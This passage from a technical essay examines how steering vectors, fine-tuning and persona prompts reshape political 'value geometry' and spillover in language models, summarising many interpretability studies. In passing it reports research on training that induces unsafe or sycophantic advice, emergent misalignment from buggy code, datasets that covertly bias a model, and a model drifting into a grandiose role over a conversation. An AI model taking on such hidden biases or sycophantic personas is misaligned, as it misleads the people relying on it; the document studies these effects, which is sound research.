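By these tests, loss of restraint probably contributed to the extreme answers in Graham and colleagues' experiments, but it can't explain why opposite training data moved ordinary answers in opposite directions. Rejecting facts can't explain the music result. A change of speaker explains both the opposite shifts and the different endpoints, so it currently looks like the best explanation of the main effect. A good test would be to write the same free-market arguments in the voices of a libertarian professor and a religious conservative, then train several copies of a model on each version. Graham and colleagues ran a similar test when they rewrote their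 economics answers in a friendlier tone and got a different endpoint, but they trained each version only once.

The explanations also imply different things about value geometry. If stances affect each other because their features lie close together, the model has a literal geometry of angles between directions. If training changes which character the model plays, the spillover reflects which opinions tend to occur together in those characters, so the geometry is a pattern of correlations. Shared neurons are compatible with either explanation, but if one set of neurons shifts the model's stance on every topic to the right, it is little help in finding which topics are closest.

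Training one stance can change others by making the model lose its restraint or reject facts, even if the values behind those stances are unrelated. A model that loses its restraint may endorse both revolutionary violence and racial hierarchy, although almost no one holds both views and the two may be unconnected inside the model. A model that comes to doubt climate science may stop supporting a carbon tax while caring about the environment as much as before.

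## Can different geometries produce the same result?

Several of these explanations could lead to the same answers, which is one reason they are hard to tell apart. Even in the simplest case, where every attitude is a direction in activation space, knowing how far a model moved on economics and on sentencing would not tell us the angle between those two directions. The result also depends on the vector the researcher chose, the coordinates used to measure the angle and, for fine-tuning, the data, the optimiser and the starting point.

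### One target, many vectors

Let activations have two coordinates, and let the model's score on an attitude be the product of its activation with a fixed vector, the readout. Say the readout is $a = (1, 0)$ for right-leaning economics and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ for tough sentencing. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Now compare two pushes:

$$s = (1, 0): \quad a \cdot s = 1, \quad b \cdot s = 0.6$$

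$$s = (1, -0.75): \quad a \cdot s = 1, \quad b \cdot s = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$$

Someone who used the first vector would conclude that the two attitudes are entangled, while someone who used the second on the same model would conclude that they are independent. Any vector $(1, t)$ moves economics by 1 and sentencing by $0.6 + 0.8t$, which can be any number. With thousands of dimensions, a researcher could choose the side effects on many attitudes at once, as long as no readout is a linear combination of the others.

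Different models can also produce the same endpoint. If the push $(1, 0)$ moves sentencing by 0.6, we learn only that the first entry of $b$ is 0.6. The second entry could be 0, 0.8 or 6, making the angle between the readouts 0, 53 or 84 degrees. We can calculate a single angle from the result only if we assume both readouts have length 1, and questionnaire scores have no natural unit that would justify that assumption.

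The angle $\theta$ between the readouts does set a minimum length for a push that moves one attitude without the other. The shortest vector that moves economics by 1 has length 1, while $(1, -0.75)$, which also leaves sentencing unchanged, has length 1.25. In general, leaving sentencing unchanged makes the shortest push $1/\sin\theta$ times as long. At 10 degrees, it would have to be almost six times as long.

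### Do different vectors really steer alike?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, that many different vectors have the same effect on everything the model writes. For small pushes, a matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) converts a change in the activation into a change in the logits. If $n$ is a vector with $Jn = 0$, then

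$$J(v + n) = Jv$$

so adding $n$ to a steering vector changes nothing in the output. It can still change the angles. Suppose activations have a third coordinate that no readout uses, and the steering vectors for economics and sentencing are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Adding $(0, 0, 1)$ to both raises the cosine to 0.8. Adding it to one and subtracting it from the other lowers the cosine to -0.2. All three pairs steer the model identically.

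The algebra is right, but it applies only if such an $n$ exists, and the evidence for that is weaker. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts and found that they varied noticeably along only about 60 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions in any model. Also, pushing activations along a dimension where they rarely vary can still affect the output.

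They also ran experiments on Llama and on Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. According to a classifier, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed how strongly the text expressed the trait, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector had.

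Venkatesh and Kurapath support their claim by noting that adding a perpendicular vector shifted the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But in a high-dimensional space, a random replacement is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the two lie about $\sqrt{2}$ lengths apart, while adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by only one length. If all directions mattered equally, we would therefore expect a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were somewhat lower, so a weaker form of the claim may hold for that model.

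I read these results as support for the two-dimensional example rather than for the proof, because vectors with the same effect on the target trait can have very different effects on the rest of the output. For anyone interested in spillover, this is the more troubling possibility, since the rest of the output includes the other attitudes. The vectors that steered values well without following Schwartz's circle are probably another case of this.

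Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar result with vectors that researchers might use in practice. Braun computed steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about its behaviour and personality, with seven ways of phrasing the training prompts. For the same behaviour, different phrasings gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the individual training pairs agreed on a direction, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along it. Researchers can easily check both before interpreting the angle between two political vectors.

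Crowding can also cause spillover between unrelated attitudes. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts that a model has to fit into two dimensions, far fewer than real models have. The most even arrangement puts the three concepts' lines 60 degrees apart, so a push of 1 along any of them moves the other two by 0.5 in one direction or the other.

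### Stretching the coordinates

Now keep the steering vectors fixed, at $(1, 0)$ for economics and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for sentencing, and change the coordinates instead. Double the second coordinate of every activation and halve the second entry of every readout. The sentencing readout becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$, and every score stays the same:

$$0.6\,h_1 + 0.4\,(2h_2) = 0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2$$

A steering vector is a displacement of the activation, so it stretches too, and the one for sentencing becomes $(0.6, 1.6)$. Its cosine with $(1, 0)$ is now

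$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1.6^2}} = 0.35$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the economics push on sentencing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cosine between the steering vectors | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Cosine between the readouts | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The two attitudes now appear farther apart if we compare their steering vectors and closer together if we compare their probes, even though the model's answers have not changed.

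Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that this freedom exists where a language model chooses its next word. The probability of word $y$ after text $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector for the word. If we multiply every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of its transpose, all the probabilities stay the same. Training rewards the model only for its probabilities, so it has no direct reason to prefer one set of angles to another.

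There is less freedom to change the geometry earlier in the network, because most models rescale activations by their length at every layer, and stretching one axis would disturb that. An angle measured in the model's own coordinates, which requires access to the weights, is therefore a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers should show that an angle is stable across random seeds and training runs before treating it as anything more general.

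They also list which quantities stay the same under different changes of coordinates. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave cosines unchanged, but only rotations preserve lengths. The product of a readout with a steering vector stays the same under any invertible change, because the changes to the two cancel. This is a good reason to describe entanglement by the effect $b \cdot s$ rather than by a cosine. It also counts in favour of the forecast by Ong and colleagues, which uses such a product. Its predicted side effects had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine.

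### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

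To find one, they assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. A change of coordinates also changes $\Sigma$, and the two effects cancel. Treat the two directions in the example as differences between word vectors, and suppose $\Sigma$ starts out as the identity matrix. After the stretch, $\Sigma^{-1}$ has entries 1 and 1/4 on its diagonal, and the similarity is still 0.60. The choice isn't unique. In $d$ dimensions the requirement leaves $d$ numbers free, and Park and colleagues simply take the most convenient option. Their experiments on Llama 2 7B gave some evidence that the result respects the meaning of concepts.

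The remedy has serious problems for political values. The method needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, and no such pair separates a supporter of free markets from an opponent. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises the same objection for truthfulness, and adds that one pair of words can stand for several concepts.

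Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes almost everything look perpendicular. They tested the related geometry that Park and colleagues later proposed for categories such as animals and mammals. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to those for sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Random categories that put "toaster" with "penguin" gave the same pattern, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. One can therefore learn little about two values from finding them perpendicular in this geometry.

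The definition of a causal inner product is also a problem, because it requires causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. Support for free markets and support for harsh sentencing are causally separable, since people can favour free markets with or without favouring harsh sentencing. Park and colleagues consider this requirement an advantage. They write that if French text were mostly about men, a probe could absorb that association, while their representation would leave it out. But researchers studying value geometry want to find such associations.

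### What a training step measures

Fine-tuning involves no steering vector, so it might seem to avoid these choices. Let $s_A(\theta)$ and $s_B(\theta)$ be a model's scores on two items, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. The gradient $\nabla s_A$ lists how much the score on A changes per unit change in each weight. A small training step that raises A is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla s_A$$

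where $\eta$ is the size of the step. For a small enough step, the change in any score is the product of its gradient with the change in the weights, so

$$\Delta s_B \approx \eta\,\nabla s_A \cdot \nabla s_B \qquad \Delta s_A \approx \eta\,\|\nabla s_A\|^2$$

Training on A therefore changes B in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. The table of these inner products for all pairs of items is the neural tangent kernel. It measures similarity in weight space, where two items are similar if they depend on the same weights in the same way.

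This isn't the same as similarity between activation directions. Take a single layer with weight matrix $W$, which receives the activation $h_A$ for an economics question and $h_B$ for a sentencing question. The scores are $s_A = a \cdot W h_A$ and $s_B = b \cdot W h_B$, and the inner product of the gradients works out as

$$\nabla s_A \cdot \nabla s_B = (a \cdot b)\,(h_A \cdot h_B)$$

The value is the product of two factors, one comparing the readouts and the other comparing the questions. A value of 0.3 could come from closely related attitudes and rather different questions (0.6 × 0.5), or from loosely related attitudes and questions that the model represents identically (0.3 × 1). For a whole network, the value is the sum of many such products, with one or more for each layer.

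The format of the training data can therefore affect spillover even if the opinions in it stay the same. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compared 120 fine-tuned models and found that behaviour learned under a system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The behaviour tended to spread less if, before training, the activations under the training prompt were further from the model's default.

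The starting point matters too. Ren and Sutherland's analysis of fine-tuning, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents it, splits the effect of one training example $(x, y)$ on the answer to another question $x'$ into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x', x)\;\mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the kernel. $\mathcal{G}$ measures how far the model's current answer is from the training answer, so training changes a model little if it already gives that answer. $\mathcal{A}$ depends on the model's current probabilities for the other question, and is small if one answer already has nearly all the probability. Two models with the same kernel could therefore show quite different spillover because one started further to the left.

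The optimiser also affects the result. Adam, which most developers use, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so at first all the weights move by about the same amount. Suppose training raises A, with $\nabla s_A = (1, 0.1)$ and $\nabla s_B = (0.2, -1)$. Plain gradient descent changes B in proportion to $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. With equal steps, the change is proportional to $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, so B moves in the opposite direction and by more.

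### Why long training breaks the approximation

The formula for $\Delta s_B$ uses gradients at the starting weights, but training changes the weights. Suppose that when A has moved by $x$, B has moved by $0.6x - 0.1x^2$. At $x = 0.5$, B has moved by 0.275, close to the 0.3 that the first-order formula predicts. At $x = 6$, B is back where it started, so the endpoint would suggest that A and B were unrelated. The kernel also changes during training, and *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that the network's "notion of 'similarity' evolves".

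It is less clear how soon this matters in practice. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the theory to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks. When they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often, but not always, behaved as a fixed kernel would predict. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how far a fine-tuned model can stray from the approximation when training keeps the weights close to their starting values. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. So a short fine-tuning run may preserve which attitudes are closest to the target even when the approximation no longer predicts the size of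 the spillover. I'm not aware of a test of this on political attitudes.

### Predicting value changes from the data

If a model's representations do govern how its values change, the changes should be predictable before training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to predict them, mainly with Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers measured values with 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A judge model classified which value each answer favoured more, and the researchers used these classifications to rank the values.

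For the prediction they used only the training data and the model from before training. With supervised fine-tuning, they took the difference between the activations for each training answer and for the model's own natural answer. With preference training they took the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. They averaged these differences over the dataset to get $\bar{d}$, and computed

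$$\text{predicted change in value } k \;\propto\; \bar{d} \cdot v_k$$

where $v_k$ is a vector for the value. They also tried gradients, and text embeddings that don't involve the model at all.

Most of the predictions correlated positively with the actual changes. Activations worked better for preference training, and embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. Training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. Activations predicted this moderately well, but embeddings didn't, since the text contains only ordinary programming. The methods failed on several training runs, and the write-up calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

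In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers were more harmful than what the model would have written on its own, so the difference between chosen and rejected answers poorly predicted how training would change the model.

Refusals also confounded the results. For many of the values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answer that most favours the value is a refusal, so a model that only learns to refuse more will seem to have changed all of these values at once. The researchers wrote new questions that avoid refusals, but the changes in values still correlated somewhat with how refusal-related each value had been in the original test, so a broader safety factor probably remains. Their predictions only sometimes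 did better than predictions based on refusal alone. As with good–bad for adjectives and long–short for behaviours, movement along one broad factor is easier to predict than how particular values are related.

### What would narrow the inference

Since one endpoint fits many geometries, better evidence has to come from several endpoints that the geometries would predict differently. One way is to vary the dose. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject, with many different training settings. They recorded how often each model behaved this way in the training subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another ($p_{\text{out}}$). For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to one line:

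$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching position on a bell curve. For unsafe medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variance across all models. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Two political studies could therefore report different spillover just because one trained for longer, and comparing slopes would avoid this. But the slope can also depend on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the three lowest layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the three highest. Across the unsafe-advice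 experiments, the highest layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

Interpreting a slope also requires a baseline from training on unrelated topics, because Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, rather than on which one they steered.

Training towards opposite targets is useful for a further reason besides serving as a control. Write the change in B after right-leaning and left-leaning training as

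$$R \approx gx + cx^2 \qquad L \approx -gx + cx^2$$

where $x$ is the dose, $g$ is the first-order effect and $c$ is the curvature. The opposed part of the shift is then $gx$, which reflects the inner product of the gradients. This assumes that the two datasets push equally hard, which they may not. When the researchers behind *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* swapped the chosen and rejected answers in Olmo's preference data, the model's values changed more than with the original labels, and more predictably. It was apparently easier to make this model more cautious than less.

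Researchers could also train in both directions, on economics while watching sentencing and on sentencing while watching economics. In the first-order picture, each spillover relative to its target's own movement depends on how sensitive the two scores are. With gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1.2, 1.6)$, training A moves B 1.2 times as far as A, while training B moves A only 0.3 times as far as B. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the lengths and leaves the squared cosine:

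$$1.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36 = 0.6^2$$

If the two ratios had opposite signs, or if their product exceeded 1, the first-order approximation would be wrong for that pair. Real training text complicates this test because it also changes the model's tone and vocabulary, which can affect both scores.

A more demanding experiment would move A while holding B fixed, for example by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_A + \mu\,(s_B - s_B^{\text{start}})^2$$

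where $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the ordinary training loss and $\mu$ sets the penalty for moving B. Almost any two attitudes that aren't identical should be separable this way, so success alone would show little. The interesting quantity is the cost. In the two-dimensional example, the cost was a push 1.25 times as long, and it rises steeply as the readouts come together. But length depends on the coordinates: after the stretch, the same push is 1.8 times as long. It would be better to measure the cost in extra training examples, or in lost accuracy on other tasks, and compare it across many pairs of attitudes. The researchers would also need new questions about B, since a model can learn to leave its answers to the penalised questions alone and change its answers to similar ones. The narrow solutions to emergent misalignment, which needed larger changes to the weights, suggest that such costs are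 measurable.

Finally, predictions are more informative if researchers make them before training, because they can fit a geometry to almost any result afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to make such predictions for datasets that look harmless but bias a model, for example towards Ronald Reagan. Before training, its method adds a representation of the data to the model's activations and asks the model about a particular bias, so researchers have to know in advance which bias to look for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) supplies many more datasets with unexpected effects, so researchers can test explanations based on personas, ordinary learning from the data and internal geometry on the same cases. For politics, a fair test would use each explanation to rank, say, twenty topics absent from the training data by how far the model's answers will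 move, and would score each ranking against a forecast that every topic moves by its usual amount.

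## Does a model have one value geometry or several?

Angles measured before steering can predict spillover only if steering doesn't change them. Inferring a model's value geometry from where it ends up after steering also assumes that the model has one fixed structure, which steering reveals. A one-sentence prompt is enough to test this assumption.

### The same words under two personas

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, with a prompt to act as a helpful AI assistant, and with their liberal and conservative personas. For each condition, they put 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the last-token activations. They also computed a separate set of 33 axes from antonyms, including good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. A word's position on an axis is the cosine between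 its activation and the axis.

With no system prompt, the words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). Under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The angles between the axes changed too:

| Cosine between | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
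|---|---|---|
| liberal and us (as opposed to them) | 0.52 | -0.48 |
| liberal and good | 0.39 | -0.47 |
| liberal and strong | 0.37 | -0.46 |
| hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| hard and good | -0.02 | 0.29 |
| hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The first three rows aren't very surprising, because the prompts contain the words "liberal" and "conservative", and a model told to speak as a liberal will probably treat "liberal" as a compliment. The changes to "hard" are more informative, since neither prompt mentions hardness.

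The changes were similar in eight models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the conservative persona's cosines from the liberal persona's, which gave 528 differences. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between pairs of models. The researchers also trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens per side. The differences between those embeddings correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the personas. A short prompt therefore seems to bring out associations much like those in each side's own language.

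The new angles also matter for behaviour. The researchers adapted Kozlowski and Boutyline's spillover test and ran it on Llama under each persona, using 1,000 words and 1,056 ordered pairs of axes. The table gives the correlation between the spillover and the cosines from each condition.

| Spillover under | Own persona's angles | Assistant's angles | Opposite persona's angles |
|---|---|---|---|
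| Liberal persona | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Conservative persona | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Where the two personas' angles differed, their spillovers tended to differ in the same way (a correlation of 0.69). Truth and morality probes trained without a persona also gave different readings on controversial statements under different personas.

### How much of the map changes

The conservative and liberal personas' geometries differ, but they seem to have much in common. "Lawyer" stays close to "attorney" under both, and kind–cruel stays close to good–bad. The spillover results also point to a large overlap. By squared correlation, the conservative persona's own angles account for 55% of the variance in its spillovers, and the liberal persona's angles account for 32%. For the liberal persona's spillovers, its own angles account for 35% and the conservative persona's angles for 19%. In both cases,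 the other persona's angles explain more than half as much variance as the persona's own.

The size of the change also depends on where one reads the activations. Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. When they instead averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences followed nearly the same pattern but were about half as large.

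*Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) gives a stronger example of this, in which one prompt produces two circular layouts of the days of the week at different tokens. David and Fomin told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one. At the end of the prompt, the layout in Gemma 4 31B matched the scrambled order (a rank correlation of 0.87) and not the usual one (-0.03). But at the token for the day itself, the activations still followed the usual order.

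The scrambled layout also affected the answers. When David and Fomin replaced one day's activation with another's, the model named the day that followed the replacement day in the scrambled order. Some smaller models kept the usual circle, so a study of a small model may miss a change that occurs in a larger one. David and Fomin leave open whether the large models build a new arrangement or rework a stored one.

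### A shared direction for preference

A model's value geometry could have both a stable part and a changing part if its personas share a direction for good and bad but place different things along it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score how much each model preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict the scores. They trained the probe only on the default assistant, with no persona prompt.

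They then gave Gemma an evil persona, whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (-0.15). The probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations still correlated positively with that persona's preferences (0.24), though this explains only about 6% of the variance. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have done badly on the evil persona. Steering gave a much stronger result. Pushing one task's tokens along the probe direction, and the other's the opposite way, changed the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas.

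The results for political personas were less consistent. Gilg and colleagues used the same probe to score political statements under a Democratic and a Republican prompt. In Qwen, the side whose statements scored higher switched with the prompt. In Gemma, the two sides' scores were far apart under the Democratic prompt and almost the same under the Republican one.

It's also unclear whether the shared direction survives fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe worked on characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. In Qwen, a probe trained on the default assistant was useless for a fine-tuned sadist, and vice versa. Most of the evidence on political spillover comes from fine-tuning, so the Qwen result is a reason to doubt that a politically trained model still uses the original model's directions.

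### Reversals during a conversation

A model can also take on a role gradually, without any system prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised the result as a margin:

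$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^+$ is the factual answer to question $q$, and $a^-$ is the non-factual one. The margin is negative if the non-factual answers score higher overall.

The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and it should reverse its answers. Within a few exchanges the margin turned negative, and so did the margin of a similar probe for ethical answers. This could mean that the probes had learned which answer the model is expected to give. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a factuality direction that didn't change with the instruction.

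This sturdier direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the margin on chakra questions was negative and the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 78% to 0%. The margin on general science questions had changed little.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge hasn't changed. The researchers replayed the chakra conversation to Gemma, which hadn't written it. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4B version.

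The effect of steering could also reverse depending on the context. Steering that made Gemma answer "yes" more often in an empty conversation made it answer "no" more often after the chakra conversation. After a conversation about consciousness, the same kind of steering worked as intended. A spillover measured in one context may therefore have the opposite sign in another.

This is indirect evidence about political values, since the researchers tested only a few conversations and used the ethics probe only on opposite day. But a political conversation might have a similar effect, and this could have happened in Timoneda's audit of Grok.

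### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning might change a model's value geometry more permanently than a prompt does. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and its base version 84 sentence openings, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". Tam then measured how far each model's activations lay along the partisan direction found earlier in the instruction-tuned model.

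The base model's scores ranged from -0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's from -0.01 to 0.39. Their answers differed in a similar way. Given the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the foundation's voice, while the tuned model introduced the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

Five recognisably partisan features from Tam's sparse autoencoder were sometimes active in the base model but exactly zero in the tuned model on all 84 prompts. Tam then added single features to the activations. Adding a feature for attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that instruction tuning compresses the partisan signal and disconnects it from the output but leaves the direction in place.

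The connection is probably weaker but still there. In Tam's earlier experiments, pushing along the full direction changed the tuned model's answers. In the new test, a single feature moved the partisan score by at most 1.5, while the full direction moved it by 12, so the single-feature pushes may have been too small to change the tuned model's answers.

Tam also hasn't shown that the two models share a partisan direction. The direction came from the tuned model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores on it as partisan leanings without a separate probe. The compression may not be specific to politics. Across the 84 prompts, the tuned model used only 244 different features and the base model used 706, so the tuned model's activations may be more alike in most respects.

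Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on two other properties, computing each direction separately in each version. The truthfulness directions were very similar, and a probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned model as one trained on the tuned model itself. The refusal directions were very different. The tuned model refused every harmless request in the test when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's was added.

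A political direction could behave like the one for truthfulness or the one for refusal. Knowledge of what each party believes probably comes from the original training, like truthfulness, while the habit of presenting both sides probably comes from later training, like refusal. A comparison of value geometry between a base model and a tuned one should therefore compute the directions separately in each and check whether they work in the other. Otherwise, a change in the angles may only mean that the base model's direction no longer works in the tuned model. The weaker match with Schwartz's circle after instruction tuning is also ambiguous, because tuning may have rearranged the values or just left less variation for estimating them.

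Balanced answers from a tuned model don't show that its partisan associations are gone. A base model takes on whatever voice the prompt suggests, so the average of its answers isn't a position it holds.

### When steering moves the map

Suppose a push gradually takes Llama from its liberal persona to its conservative one. At the start, the cosine between "conservative" and "good" is -0.39, and at the end it is 0.47. If it rises evenly along the way, the total effect on "good" for one unit of push is

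$$\int_0^1 (-0.39 + 0.86x)\,dx = 0.04$$

where $x$ is the share of the push completed. Someone who assumed a single fixed angle would put it at about 88 degrees and conclude that the two directions were unrelated, although they are clearly related at both ends.

Whether steering changes the geometry probably depends on the method. Kozlowski and colleagues steered at a single token, three quarters of the way through the network, and angles measured without steering predicted the spillover fairly well, so the geometry seems to have stayed mostly the same. A persona prompt does change the geometry.

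A steering vector might change it too if the push is strong enough. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and examples in the prompt as two ways of shifting the same odds between two concepts or personas, $c$ and $c'$:

$$\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} = \text{starting log-odds} + f(m) + g(N)$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the amount of context. The fitted model predicted the amount of context at which one persona would overtake the other, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual values. If steering can switch a model to another persona, it can presumably also give the model that persona's angles.

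We don't know whether fine-tuning changes a model's value geometry. If fine-tuning on right-leaning economics changes which character a model plays, it probably also changes the angles. Graham and colleagues didn't measure the angles, so we can't tell whether views on economics and crime were already linked in GPT-4.1 or became linked during fine-tuning. Researchers could find out by measuring the angles in an open model before and after fine-tuning and checking which set better predicts the spillover.

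### Is the rule of change stable?

A defender of value geometry could accept all this and reply that the map changes in a regular way. If the angles can be predicted from the persona, then the rule relating personas to angles is a stable structure, and researchers could study that rule instead of a single map.

Some evidence supports such a rule. The liberal–conservative differences were similar in all eight models, and embeddings trained on partisan text partly predicted them. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for regularities in how context moves concepts in general. They put about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, which asked about things like the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then recorded how far and in which direction each word's activation moved.

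The words didn't all move in the same direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

The pattern also carried over between models. To predict how a word $w$ would move in a second model, the researchers averaged the movements of other words in that model:

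$$\hat{\phi}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

Here $\phi(w_j)$ is the movement of word $w_j$ in the second model, and $s_j$ is how similarly $w$ and $w_j$ moved in the first model. These predictions were clearly better than predictions made with shuffled weights, for both the size and direction of the movement.

The evidence on truth directions is more mixed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changed these directions more than random context did. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probes often responded even to context that should make no difference to whether a statement is true. A rule for political values would also have to account for the effects of irrelevant details in the prompt.

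The evidence also isn't enough to establish a rule for political personas. Hu, Niu and Varma studied only base models and didn't use personas. Kozlowski and colleagues compared only one pair of personas, so we can't infer from their results where a libertarian or a religious socialist would fall. A better test would measure the angles under many political personas, fit a rule to some of them, and predict the angles for the rest.

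If the rule held up, it would describe how a model represents different speakers rather than a set of values that the model holds. We could still learn little about those representations from one steered endpoint without knowing which speaker the model had come to resemble. But the rule could help explain some puzzling results, such as why Graham and colleagues' economics and music training led to different endpoints. If researchers repeated that experiment on an open model, they could check whether the angles after each kind of training matched the angles when the model was prompted to answer as a free-market economist or a country music fan.

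## Do a model's associations tell us anything about society?

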